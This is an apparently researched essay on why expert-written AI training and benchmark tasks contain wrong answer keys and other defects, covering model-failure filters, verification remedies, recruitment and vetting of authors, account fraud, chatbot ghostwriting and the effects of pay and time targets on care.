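HLE's organisers tested each question on several leading models before people reviewed it. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 submission attempts. About 13,000 questions passed and went on to human review, and 2,500 made it into the final set.

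Fewer than one attempt in five thus reached reviewers. By the rule of thumb above, if 3% of the attempts had a wrong key, about 16% of the questions that reached reviewers would have one too. This is a rough illustration, because contributors could revise a question and try again, so the 70,000 attempts may include several versions of the same question. Retrying could itself do some harm, because an author who keeps rewording a question until the models fail may stop at a version that has become ambiguous.

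Human reviewers had to catch the wrong answers that passed the filter, but they did not have to verify an author's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. Someone who knows the field can spot a silly question in that time, but will often miss a sign error in a long derivation. Later audits found error rates of 15% to 40%, about what one would expect from a strong filter followed by a quick check.

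The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They chose the winners on quality, but a question that any model could answer had almost no chance of reaching the judges.

### Honest mistakes and trick questions

Even if task writers didn't know about the filter, they would make ordinary mistakes, and the filter would keep the questions that contained them. But writers do know about it, and with money and credit at stake, they have a reason to look for whatever makes models fail. A question that requires deep reasoning is one option, but one built on an obscure fact or a misleading phrase may take less work to write.

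FutureHouse criticised an HLE question that asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, measured as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists in Russia made the first atoms that year, and each lasted about a millisecond. Chemists group oganesson with the noble gases because of its place in the periodic table, but they predict that it would be a solid and fairly reactive. So the key depends on counting oganesson as a gas, which it probably isn't, and on counting atoms that decayed almost at once as part of the Earth. Metacelsus, commenting on *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, thought the question writers had aimed for "gotchas" rather than deep questions.

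HLE's physics questions suggest that this was not an isolated case. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason, started from 144 text-only questions with exact answers. The researchers wanted problems that take several steps of physical reasoning, so they discarded 45, including questions that asked only for the exponents in a little-known theory. Three others described imaginary universes whose rules were too loose to determine an answer. Of the 99 questions they kept and reviewed closely, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. That share is well below the Yale-led team's 86 of 98, but the Yale-led audit covered only questions that a strong model had failed and also counted missing assumptions.

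Checking the answer key catches honest mistakes but does little about trick questions, since an obscure question can have a correct key and still be a poor use of a training run. To discourage trick questions, the buyer has to change what it pays for. *Models in the Loop* (2021) describes an arrangement in which workers writing reading-comprehension questions earned a bonus for questions a model got wrong but could also submit ones it got right. The data still improved the models trained on it more than ordinary data did, though the training sets were small.

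### Earlier experiments with adversarial data

Researchers were debating this before experts such as surgeons were hired to write tasks. In adversarial data collection, people try to write examples that a model gets wrong, while the model answers them live. Nie, Williams and colleagues paid crowd workers to do this with short passages for *Adversarial NLI* (2019). Each worker received a passage and a target label, which specified whether to write a statement that was definitely true, definitely false or neither, given the passage. If the model chose a different label, two other people judged the statement, and a third broke any tie.

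The team ran three rounds, training a stronger model after each of the first two, so its figures can be used to test the arithmetic directly. In round one, the model disagreed with the worker on 29.7% of statements, and the checkers confirmed 18.3% as real model errors. In round two, the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%, and in round three, 17.5% and 8.6%. Confirmed errors fell by more than half over the three rounds, while unconfirmed ones fell only from about 11% of statements to 9%. Unconfirmed examples therefore rose from 38% to 51% of all disagreements. Some of them were merely debatable rather than wrongly labeled, but the pattern matches the table above.

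Nie and colleagues also trained separate models on confirmed and unconfirmed examples. The confirmed examples were much more useful, and in the later rounds a model trained on unconfirmed ones did no better than chance.

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the method into a public platform. They argued that static tests stop being useful too quickly and that people can keep finding weaknesses those tests miss. They acknowledged that the method costs more, at about $1.00 per example in *Adversarial NLI* compared with $0.50 for an older dataset of the same type, and that the cost rises as models become harder to fool. They also recommended mixing in ordinary data, because models trained only on adversarial questions had done worse on ordinary ones.

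Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting examples that models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Filtering out the examples a model gets right can remove every test of a skill it already has, which makes the benchmark narrower. It also rewards new models for making different mistakes from the old one rather than fewer. Bowman and Dahl still wanted harder tests, because distinguishing 98.0% accuracy from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as much data as distinguishing 80% from 81%. But they thought the difficulty should come from better design, with labels checked separately.

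Advocates and critics of collecting examples that fool models agreed that the examples need checking. Dynabench's organisers, who were advocates, had other people verify every such example. This was easier for them because judging one sentence against a paragraph takes seconds, whereas checking a condensed-matter problem can take a physicist most of a day.

### A minimum pass rate

The easiest remedy is to require a minimum pass rate. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The reasoning is that a single success shows that a model can reach the answer.

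Requiring at least one match with the key is a weaker test for wrong keys than it sounds. If a model has a chance *p* of matching the key on each attempt, its chance of at least one match in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the key is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer 2% of the time, it has a 73% chance of matching the key at least once in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 128. If the task is sound and the model solves it 1% of the time, it has only a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. So the rule can reject a good hard task more often than one with a wrong key.

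How well the minimum works depends on the kind of mistake. No model will match a key with a stray digit in the middle of a long number, so the minimum removes it. A wrong multiple-choice key can get through because a model can easily match it by guessing. Natural slips fall in between, since a model may make the same one. In the geometry problem from Anthropic's training, the wrong label was exactly double the true area, which is what a student gets by forgetting to halve base times height.

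The wrong keys that pass are also the ones that can do damage. A wrong key that the model never matches only wastes computing. But if one attempt in a group of 64 matches, the weighting formula from the first section gives it a weight of about +7.9, compared with +1.73 for each accepted attempt when two in eight are accepted. Training would then push the model strongly towards a wrong answer.

The best test of this remedy is the SWE-Gym experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who replaced the 77 never-solved tasks in a set of 512. This removed 40% of the tasks whose tests reject correct fixes, but the ones removed had supplied only 4% of the groups of attempts on defective tasks from which the model learned anything. The model gained an average of 0.9 points across two benchmarks from the filtered set, compared with 1.4 from the original set and 3.9 from the audited one.

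One task that passed such a filter asked for a warning that a feature would soon disappear, without saying how to word it. The hidden test required the exact sentence from the original project. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. The resulting 25% pass rate looks ideal, although it depended on matching the original wording.

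SWE-Gym's typical defect is an over-strict test, which still accepts some correct fixes. A wrong answer key rejects every correct answer, so a minimum pass rate should remove wrong keys more reliably than it removed over-strict tests. Even so, the experiment shows that a middling pass rate is weak evidence that the reward is right.

The rule also requires enough computing for 64 or 128 attempts at every task, and it discards sound tasks that no model can yet solve. Before the researchers fixed the share of never-solved tasks at 15%, such tasks made up 54% of the pool they drew from. Most of those they audited were defective, but about 17% did not reject correct fixes. In the audited training set, which included some tasks with repaired prompts, the model began to solve tasks it had never solved before, passing 7.6% of attempts over the course of training. On the defective ones it stayed at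 0.8%. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested including some tasks with a 0% pass rate because they become learnable later. Without a minimum pass rate, though, a buyer needs another way to tell hard tasks from broken ones.

### Confirmation by a second solver

A blind solve by a second expert can show that a task with a 0% pass rate is hard rather than broken. The worst row of the table has 45 sound tasks and 98 wrong keys. Suppose the second expert solves 80% of the sound tasks and, like the model, matches 2% of the wrong keys. If the company keeps only the tasks on which the expert agrees with the key, it is left with 36 sound tasks and two wrong ones. The error rate falls from 69% to about 5%.

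*Adversarial NLI* gives some support for this on easier material. After other people had confirmed the examples, a linguist reviewed 500 from each round and found only 3–4% ambiguous or debatable.

Checking tasks takes more expert time as models improve. In this example, the second expert attempts 143 tasks to yield 38, or nearly four attempts per accepted task, compared with 1.4 when the model solves only 10% of sound tasks. The company also loses nine of the 45 sound tasks because the expert got them wrong. On very hard tasks, an expert might solve only 40%, and the company would lose 27 of the 45. A third expert could rescue some by settling the disagreements, but that would take more expert time.

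The calculation also assumes that the two experts make mistakes independently. If they learned a convention from the same textbook, or work from the same faulty instructions, they will sometimes make the same error. If the second expert repeated 20% of the author's mistakes, about 20 wrong keys would survive, and the error rate would be 35% instead of 5%. A second solver with a different background is therefore worth choosing, even if that person is slower.

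### When models agree on a different answer

The filter records only that the models failed, which discards the useful information in their answers. If five models fail with five different answers, the task is probably hard, but if all five agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is worth rechecking. The Alibaba team used model answers this way to flag suspect HLE questions.

Suppose the models agree on the right answer to 80% of tasks, whatever the key says, and agree on a wrong answer to 10% of the sound tasks they fail. Of the 278 tasks that survive the filter in that row of the table, the check flags 78 with wrong keys and 18 sound ones. An expert then has to examine 96 tasks instead of 278. Of the unflagged tasks, 11% have wrong keys, compared with 35% of all 278. Better models make the filter worse but improve this check, because they find more of the wrong keys. The check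 only works when a program can compare the answers, so it can't be used for tasks like the contract memo.

Agreement among models can't by itself show whether an answer key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined by hand 27 items on which every text-generating model in its panel disagreed with the reference about which of two responses was better. Some references were plainly wrong, such as one that ranked a single sentence describing a project above a structured draft of a white paper. In other cases both responses were correct and differed only in formatting, so the choice was a matter of taste. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) found 15 questions that all 60 of its models got wrong. Most asked for the best option rather than the only correct one, and several needed knowledge of unusual subjects such as casino systems.

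Models are also trained on much of the same text, so they make some of the same mistakes. A good task that exposes a shared mistake can look exactly like a task with a wrong key. If the lawyer in the first section had asked for the most that the vendor could owe after a data leak, five models might all fail to apply the cap in clause 12 and give the same wrong figure. A company that automatically deleted such tasks would lose some of the best tasks it had paid for, and one that replaced the key with the models' answer would train the next model to make the same mistake. An expert should therefore decide each flagged case, preferably after working out an answer without seeing the key or the models' answers.

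## How are expert authors recruited and vetted?

Blind solves and rulings on disputed keys require capable experts, and data companies have to find thousands of them. Mercor counts about 30,000 professionals on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article from The Verge and New York Magazine. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Buyers pay in large part for speed. One founder told Barber and Denain that the established data companies' main advantage is that "they have the guys", so they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire.

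### From advertisement to first task

Katya, the worker mentioned in the first section, had worked in content marketing. She found the job through a LinkedIn post by a firm called Crossing Hurdles, which offered copywriting from $45 an hour. The link led to a Mercor page that asked her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI system named Melvin. She thought it was a scam and closed the tab. Some weeks later, still unemployed, she accepted an invitation to apply. Melvin asked specific questions about her CV. Mercor then offered her work on the condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

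Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a listing for work paying $50 to $60 an hour, sets out similar steps. The work includes writing research questions and answers to train language models. Applicants need a recent or unfinished master's degree, or a bachelor's from a "prestigious institution" and two to three years of relevant experience. They send a CV, talk to the AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a short paid assessment. Anyone who refers a successful applicant can earn up to $240. Referrals may bring in candidates a good author can vouch for, but the bonus also gives people a reason to refer everyone they know and coach them through the assessment.

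Successful applicants work as independent contractors, so a company can drop them at any time. In practice they are on probation for the whole job and can lose their place however good their work is. Katya's first project paused after two days and never resumed. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed.

### What documented projects required

Companies probably vet experts most carefully for the benchmarks they publish, since these carry the company's name. For GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI wanted experts with at least four years' experience and a record of promotion and management responsibility (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

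Mercor tested applicants' writing more directly for the benchmark in *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025). Applicants had a 30- to 45-minute interview, and the best then took a paid test, lasting one to two hours, in writing prompts and rubrics. Mercor favoured people who had labelled data before and dropped under-performers during the project. It later recruited experts with longer careers for *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) and *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026).

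In medical projects, the title "physician" can cover very different levels of experience. The 160 physicians who reviewed questions and answers for *SafeMed-R1* (2026) included some chief medical officers, but nearly half were in the first two years of residency, the specialist training that follows medical school. They were formally required to have a degree in clinical medicine and be able to spot wrong or misleading answers. Most of the physicians who wrote and scored the responses used to set the pass mark for *ClinConsensus* (2026) were also residents.

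| Source | Experts | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals in 44 occupations | Minimum 4 years, mean 14 |
| Bencheck and colleagues | 137 in banking, consulting, law and medicine | Mean of at least 7 years |
| Vidgen and colleagues | 256, including bankers, consultants and lawyers | Mean 12.9 years, median 11 |
| Benchek and colleagues | 42 in accounting | Mean 12.6 years, median 11; 52% had worked at a Big Four firm |
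| *SafeMed-R1* | 160 physicians | 47% first- or second-year residents |
| *ClinConsensus* | 135 physicians | 59% residents |

OpenAI and Mercor each describe how they chose these experts, but neither gives the share of applicants it accepted. That share would be more useful to a buyer than the experts' average career length, because even an excellent test achieves little if nearly everyone passes.

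### What predicts good work?

Personnel psychologists have studied a similar question for about a century. They measure a selection method by its validity, the correlation between applicants' results and their later job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of this research. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported considerably lower validities. The table draws on a follow-up article by Sackett and colleagues, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). Its last column shows how much validity varies between workplaces.

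| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Value exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample (a piece of the actual job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
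| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Several of the estimates fell because they now include a smaller statistical adjustment. Employers see only how the people they hired perform, and those people resemble each other more than the applicants did. This makes a test look less predictive than it is, so researchers adjust its correlation with performance upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested people already in the job, whom their employers had usually chosen by other means, so a large adjustment was seldom justified. Some psychologists dispute the new figure for mental ability, arguing that it rests on subjective choices about when to adjust. The estimate for work samples probably fell because of newer data, since Schmidt and Hunter's figure for them contained no such adjustment.

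How much a selection method improves hiring depends on both its validity and the share of applicants accepted. Schmidt and Hunter calculate the average advantage of the people hired over all applicants, in standard deviations of performance, by multiplying the method's validity by the hires' average standardised test score. Suppose a company accepts the top fifth of applicants on a work sample with a validity of 0.33. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average test score of those accepted is 1.40, so their performance averages 0.46 standard deviations above the applicants' mean, around the 68th percentile. Choosing the fifth with the longest careers would raise the average only to the 54th percentile. If the company instead accepts four in five applicants on the work sample, their average performance is only around the 55th percentile.

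On these figures, Mercor's paid writing test is a better use of an applicant's time than adding to their CV. Mercor could also structure its AI interviews, but a three-minute interview leaves room for very few questions, and tailoring them to each CV makes applicants harder to compare. Sackett and colleagues did not cover automated interviews, so their figure of 0.42 for structured interviews can't be assumed to apply to Melvin.

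Requiring at least a few years' experience still makes sense. A lawyer who has never negotiated a contract would struggle to write a realistic one. But the evidence gives little reason to prefer someone with 15 years in practice to someone with six.

All these correlations come from ordinary jobs, where studies usually measured performance by supervisors' ratings. A project manager may rate a fast, agreeable author highly without knowing that a tenth of her answer keys are wrong. The correlations are a reasonable starting point for choosing task writers, but the predictors could well rank differently for this work.

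### Skill in a field and skill in writing tasks

A lawyer can ask a client to clarify a vague request, but when she writes a task, she has to put that information into the prompt. She must then anticipate answers she wouldn't have given herself and phrase each criterion so that a grading model applies it as she would. Legal practice gives her little training in either. Barber and Denain's interviewees also wanted task writers to know how people use AI products and to have spent a lot of time with leading models. One researcher thought a heavy user of coding tools might be better than an AI researcher at judging what is difficult for models.

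Two projects suggest that strong credentials don't guarantee sound tasks. Specialists wrote the questions in CMT-Benchmark, yet an audit found many of them defective. Vidgen and colleagues' experts averaged almost 13 years in their professions, but when other experts attempted 96 of the finished tasks from scratch, about 10% of those tasks needed a minor repair. Neither project compared its senior authors with junior ones, so the results don't show how much credentials help.

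No one seems to have published a study comparing authors' entry test scores with the defect rates of their tasks, which would settle the question. Data companies have most of the records they would need, but they would face the same statistical problem as the psychologists because they see tasks only from applicants who passed. A company could get around this by admitting a few applicants who scored just below the pass mark and auditing their tasks with extra care.

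Experts may also be given tasks outside their own subfield. A tax lawyer can honestly tick "law" on an application and then receive a task about patient data. If she is paid per accepted task, she has a reason to attempt it. Katya, hired for her writing, moved within days to judging chatbot conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

Scale AI tries to prevent bad matches with a model that recommends projects to contributors based on their background and past work. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) gives the example of a computer science graduate who starts on basic coding evaluations and moves to harder projects after doing well. This is sensible for broad fields, but matching can't make up for a shortage of specialists. If a project needs three paediatric cardiologists and the platform has one, the other two places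 can only go to poorer matches. Letting experts decline a task without losing their place on the project would probably help, since they know the limits of their competence better than a CV shows.

### False identities and sold accounts

Remote hiring attracts fraud in other industries too. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) describes how one advertisement for a remote job brought a news organisation AI-written applications and an impersonator. Employers can confirm an applicant's past jobs, and doctors and lawyers are easier to check than most because many countries keep public registers of them. But a register proves only that a qualified person of that name exists, not that the applicant is that person.

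An expert who passes an identity check can still hand the account to someone else. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated the trade in accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform. Pay there depends on the worker's country, so a European or American account is valuable to someone in Kenya or India. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked to open a new account using the details of a reporter posing as a Spanish resident. He connected through a residential proxy, a service that makes traffic appear to come from a private home, and the sign-up reached the request for the reporter's photo ID before AlgorithmWatch stopped. The man said he prepared ten such accounts a day.

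The reporters also posed as an account owner offering a worker 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya discussed the offer. One said he already worked on a Canadian account whose owner let him keep half. Another said he managed a team covering maths, physics and chemistry, and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

These are sellers' own claims, and some sellers are scammers. When the reporters tried to buy an account for $70, the seller took the money, asked for another $30, then demanded $50 more and never delivered. The size of the trade is therefore hard to judge. *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts, but the number of groups is a poor measure of how many tasks change hands. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor passes an identity check and that it monitors behaviour and closes suspicious accounts.

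When someone works on another person's account, the company's records no longer describe the author. A project manager may assign a chemistry task to an account because its holder has a doctorate, and get someone without one. If several people share an account, its past error rate predicts little about the next task. The work isn't necessarily bad, and one of the Kenyan workers said that good work was what kept an account open. Repeating the identity check at random during paid work would catch more of these substitutions than a stricter check at sign-up.

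More checks burden honest applicants, who must hand over identity papers and let a company watch their screens. Workers have sued Mercor for collecting and exposing their personal data (Bindley, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, 2026). Experts who can earn a living in other ways may be the first to refuse these checks.

### Authors who use a chatbot

An author can also pass every check and then have a chatbot write the task. Mercor's contracts forbid this, and the company told Cox (2026) that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, where the work included rating and criticising ChatGPT's responses. Two said people had lost their jobs over AI use. One saw it "all the time" and said "tons" of people had been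 caught in a group of thousands. One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter.

This is good evidence that the practice is common enough to worry managers, but it doesn't give a rate. The number caught excludes anyone who hid it well, and people who rate responses may behave differently from people who write tasks. The temptation seems at least as strong for task writers, since a chatbot can draft in a minute a rubric that would take an expert an afternoon, and tight time targets add to the temptation.

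A chatbot's draft does more damage than one careless expert's because many experts may use the same model. If fifty authors ask it for a rubric, their rubrics may all share the same faults. The developer has also paid for professional judgement and received a draft it could have generated itself. The model-failure filter may stop some of these tasks, but a task with a bland rubric can pass easily.

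Companies disagree about how to detect AI writing. Scale AI uses software to estimate the likelihood that a language model wrote a submission, and also checks for unusual behaviour. An internal document that Cox obtained bans detection tools on OpenAI projects as unreliable. It instructs reviewers to judge the overall pattern of the work instead, looking for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. It also forbids reviewers to tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because the contractor could then hide it better.

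An example shows why the reviewers' caution is justified. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions come from a chatbot, and a detector flags 80 of them along with 5% of the honest ones. Of the 125 flagged submissions, 45 are honest. A flag is a reason to look more closely, but a company that dismissed everyone flagged would lose many honest experts. Human reviewers may do no better. One of Cox's contractors said that when colleagues post an example and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes, but agreement among people who are already suspicious doesn't show how often they are wrong.

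Writing style is also a poor sign of chatbot use in many tasks, because an answer key may be a single number and an author can put a chatbot's reasoning in her own words. Monitoring software may record activity on the work computer but not on a phone. It would be harder to fake a short conversation in which the author has to explain why the key is right, or why one criterion deserves eight points and another three, but this takes another expert's time.

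The strictest rules, such as those for reviewers on the OpenAI projects, ban Grammarly and translation tools as well as ghostwriting. Mercor, by contrast, gave the experts writing its first benchmark an in-house AI tool that commented on their drafts, but held them responsible for the result. A tool that points out an ambiguous criterion leaves the judgement with the expert, so companies have good reason to supply one and log its use. Struggling authors would then have a permitted source of help, and the company would know which parts of a task AI had influenced.

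None of this vetting reveals whether a person will care about the work. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training.

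## How do pay and time targets affect rigor?

An expert acting in good faith may still skimp on checking a task when checking costs her money. The lawyer in the first section could spend an extra afternoon testing her rubric on kinds of memos she hadn't expected. That might save the task, but nobody at the data company could tell from the finished work that she had done it. Whether she does the extra testing depends partly on how the company pays her.

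### Hours, tasks and prizes

Data companies often advertise an hourly rate. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product* reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models. The title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher figure.

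Typical rates are lower and vary widely between companies. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects listings from the platforms' public job boards, and on 4 December 2026 it had 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The table shows the platforms with the lowest and highest median rates in four fields.

| Field | Lowest median | Highest median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |
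| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |

Some of the gap exists because the platforms hire in different countries, and the listings cover AI training work in general, not only task writing. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offers more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

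Authors on an hourly rate earn money for checking their work as well as drafting it. They also earn more by working slowly, and a manager who never meets them can't easily tell careful thought from idling. So companies often add a target time for each task. If the company enforces the target, the hourly rate becomes a fixed price per task. An author on $100 an hour with a target of three and a half hours gets $350 for a task however long it takes, so if she spends eight hours on it, she earns about $44 an hour.

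Some companies pay per accepted task, which rewards finishing quickly and getting past the reviewer. Authors soon learn what reviewers look for and can put less effort into everything else. Bonuses and prizes reward whatever the judges can observe. Humanity's Last Exam gave prizes to questions that models had failed, whereas GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, tied part of its question writers' bonuses to whether other experts reached the same answer. GPQA's method comes much closer to paying for correct answers.

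### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give the standard economic account of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. Earlier theory treated pay as a way to share risk and reward effort, and had trouble explaining why so many employers pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that most jobs have several parts, some easier to measure than others. Tying pay closely to the parts that are easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. In their best-known example, a school that pays teachers for pupils' test scores gives them a reason to neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests miss.

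An author divides her effort in a similar way between output, which the company can count, and checking, which it mostly can't. Let *b₁* be what an extra hour of effort on output is worth to the company, and *b₂* what an extra hour of checking is worth. Let *k* be the time she takes from checking for each hour she adds to output. If the author doesn't mind risk, the model's best rate of pay for output is

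b₁ − k·b₂.

Suppose an hour on output is worth $200, an hour of checking is worth $300, and each extra hour on output takes half an hour from checking. The company should tie only $50 of pay to each hour's output and pay the rest as a flat amount. If checking is worth $400, it should tie no pay to output. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer has good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. In the full model, the amount tied to output falls further if the author dislikes risk and her output depends partly on luck.

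The argument depends on the expert doing some checking without extra pay, out of professional pride or interest in the problem. Someone with neither will check nothing on a flat wage and may also work slowly. A company that hires such people needs a way to measure defects and must then decide how much pay should depend on the results.

### What haste earns

Suppose a company pays $800 for each accepted task. A careful author takes eight hours per task, and 5% of her tasks have a defect. A hasty author takes three and a half hours, and 30% of his tasks have one. Reviewers catch every defect, and the company pays nothing for a defective task.

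Hasty work still pays more per hour. Out of 100 tasks at $800 each, the careful author is paid for 95 and earns $76,000 for 800 hours of work, or $95 an hour. The hasty author is paid for 70 but works only 350 hours, so he earns $160 an hour. Raising the fee to $1,600 per task wouldn't change this, since the careful author would earn $190 an hour and the hasty author $320.

To make care worthwhile, the company would have to take money back for each defect as well as withholding the fee. If *P* is the fee and *c* is the share of defects that reviewers catch, the two authors earn the same per hour when the penalty is about

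P × (2.02/c − 1).

| Defects caught | Careful author, no penalty | Hasty author, no penalty | Penalty that makes them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $95 an hour | $160 an hour | $818 (about one task's pay) |
| Half | $98 an hour | $194 an hour | $2,436 (about three tasks' pay) |
| A quarter | $99 an hour | $211 an hour | $5,672 (about seven tasks' pay) |

The penalty has to grow as review gets weaker, because penalties for the few defects that reviewers catch must make up for all the ones they miss. But weak reviewers also reject sound work. Suppose they catch half of the defects and wrongly reject 10% of the sound tasks. They will reject about 12 of the careful author's 100 tasks, and roughly four in five of those will be sound. With a penalty of $2,436 per rejection, her pay drops to about $51 an hour.

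Few experts would accept such terms. Those who did would have good reason to contest every rejection and to avoid difficult subjects, where reviewers are most often wrong. Hasty authors can often escape the penalty by quitting once they owe the company more than it owes them.

A gentler version is to offer more work only to authors whose tasks pass an audit. If the careful author earns $40 an hour more than she could elsewhere, about 60 hours of future work are worth as much to her as the $2,436. This is probably the most practical incentive for most data companies, though a good author can still lose her place because of reviewers' mistakes.

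The risk of losing work discourages rushing only if authors expect the work to last, and many have little reason to. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), counts 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. In a passage that Longreads (2026) quotes, she says she was hired for and fired from seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor told her it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

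The data company may not want more care either. If it pays both authors $100 an hour and reviewers catch every defect, a sound task costs $842 in wages from the careful author and $500 from the hasty one. If reviewers catch only half of the defects, about 18% of the hasty author's delivered tasks are defective, compared with under 3% of the careful author's. The two batches will look alike to a buyer that doesn't audit, though the hasty author's is much cheaper to produce.

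### Shrinking targets

The figures of eight and three and a half hours come from a real case, but the defect rates are invented. The case appears in Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), the investigation that first reported Katya's story, which The Verge and New York Magazine published in March 2026. Dzieza interviewed a retail expert who wrote requests for analytics dashboards that a leading model would get wrong. Her target fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to reword her prompt so that they couldn't answer it, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

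Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, and nearly all said that projects became more demanding as they went on, with less time allowed and lower pay. Katya's third project was almost the same as her first, which she had enjoyed, but she now had to defeat the model as well as write the rubric, in the same time and for $8 an hour less.

A former reality-TV writer called Chris did tasks for Mercor, whose monitoring program, Insightful, tracked his work to the second. The company could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive, and if he didn't type for a few minutes, he got a message asking whether he had been working. He sometimes saw colleagues post that a difficult task had taken them over the time target, and they were gone by the next day. He began turning the program off while he read instructions, and when he ran over the target, he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid.

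Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies almost directly to software like this, which records typing well but makes an author look idle when she stops to consider whether her prompt has a second meaning. The unpaid hours also make the company's records inaccurate. If authors take six hours and log three and a half, the project manager sees a target that everyone can meet and may conclude that the next one could be lower.

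Changing requirements are one reason managers cut pay and time targets. People in the industry told Dzieza that a developer takes a first batch of tasks, tests its effect on the model and comes back with slightly different requirements. The new tasks take longer, so the price that the data company quoted is too low, and it cuts pay or hurries the experts. This pressure therefore tends to come just after the instructions have changed, when experts are most likely to misread them and most need time to ask questions.

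Better models have the same effect as a shorter time target. One linguist had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one, because the models could answer almost anything he asked. If a company keeps its time target fixed while it gets harder to write a task that models fail, authors spend time searching for one that they might have spent checking their answer keys.

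Some projects reward speed even without a time target. On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks in a group chat and everyone jumped on them "like piranhas" until none were left. A worker who spent ten minutes checking a task could miss the next one. Giving each worker a fixed allocation of tasks would remove that pressure and cost almost nothing.

Data companies told Dzieza they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something more like a full-time job. Her response is a reasonable answer to complaints about job insecurity, but it doesn't address the time targets.

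The article is strong evidence that these pressures exist at Mercor and some of its competitors, but weaker evidence of how common they are, since people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter and some workers did well, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, also covers time pressure, unpaid training and unclear evaluation metrics. Neither source compares defect rates before and after a cut in the time target, so readers have to infer the effect on quality from cases like the retail expert's.

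### Lawsuits over pay

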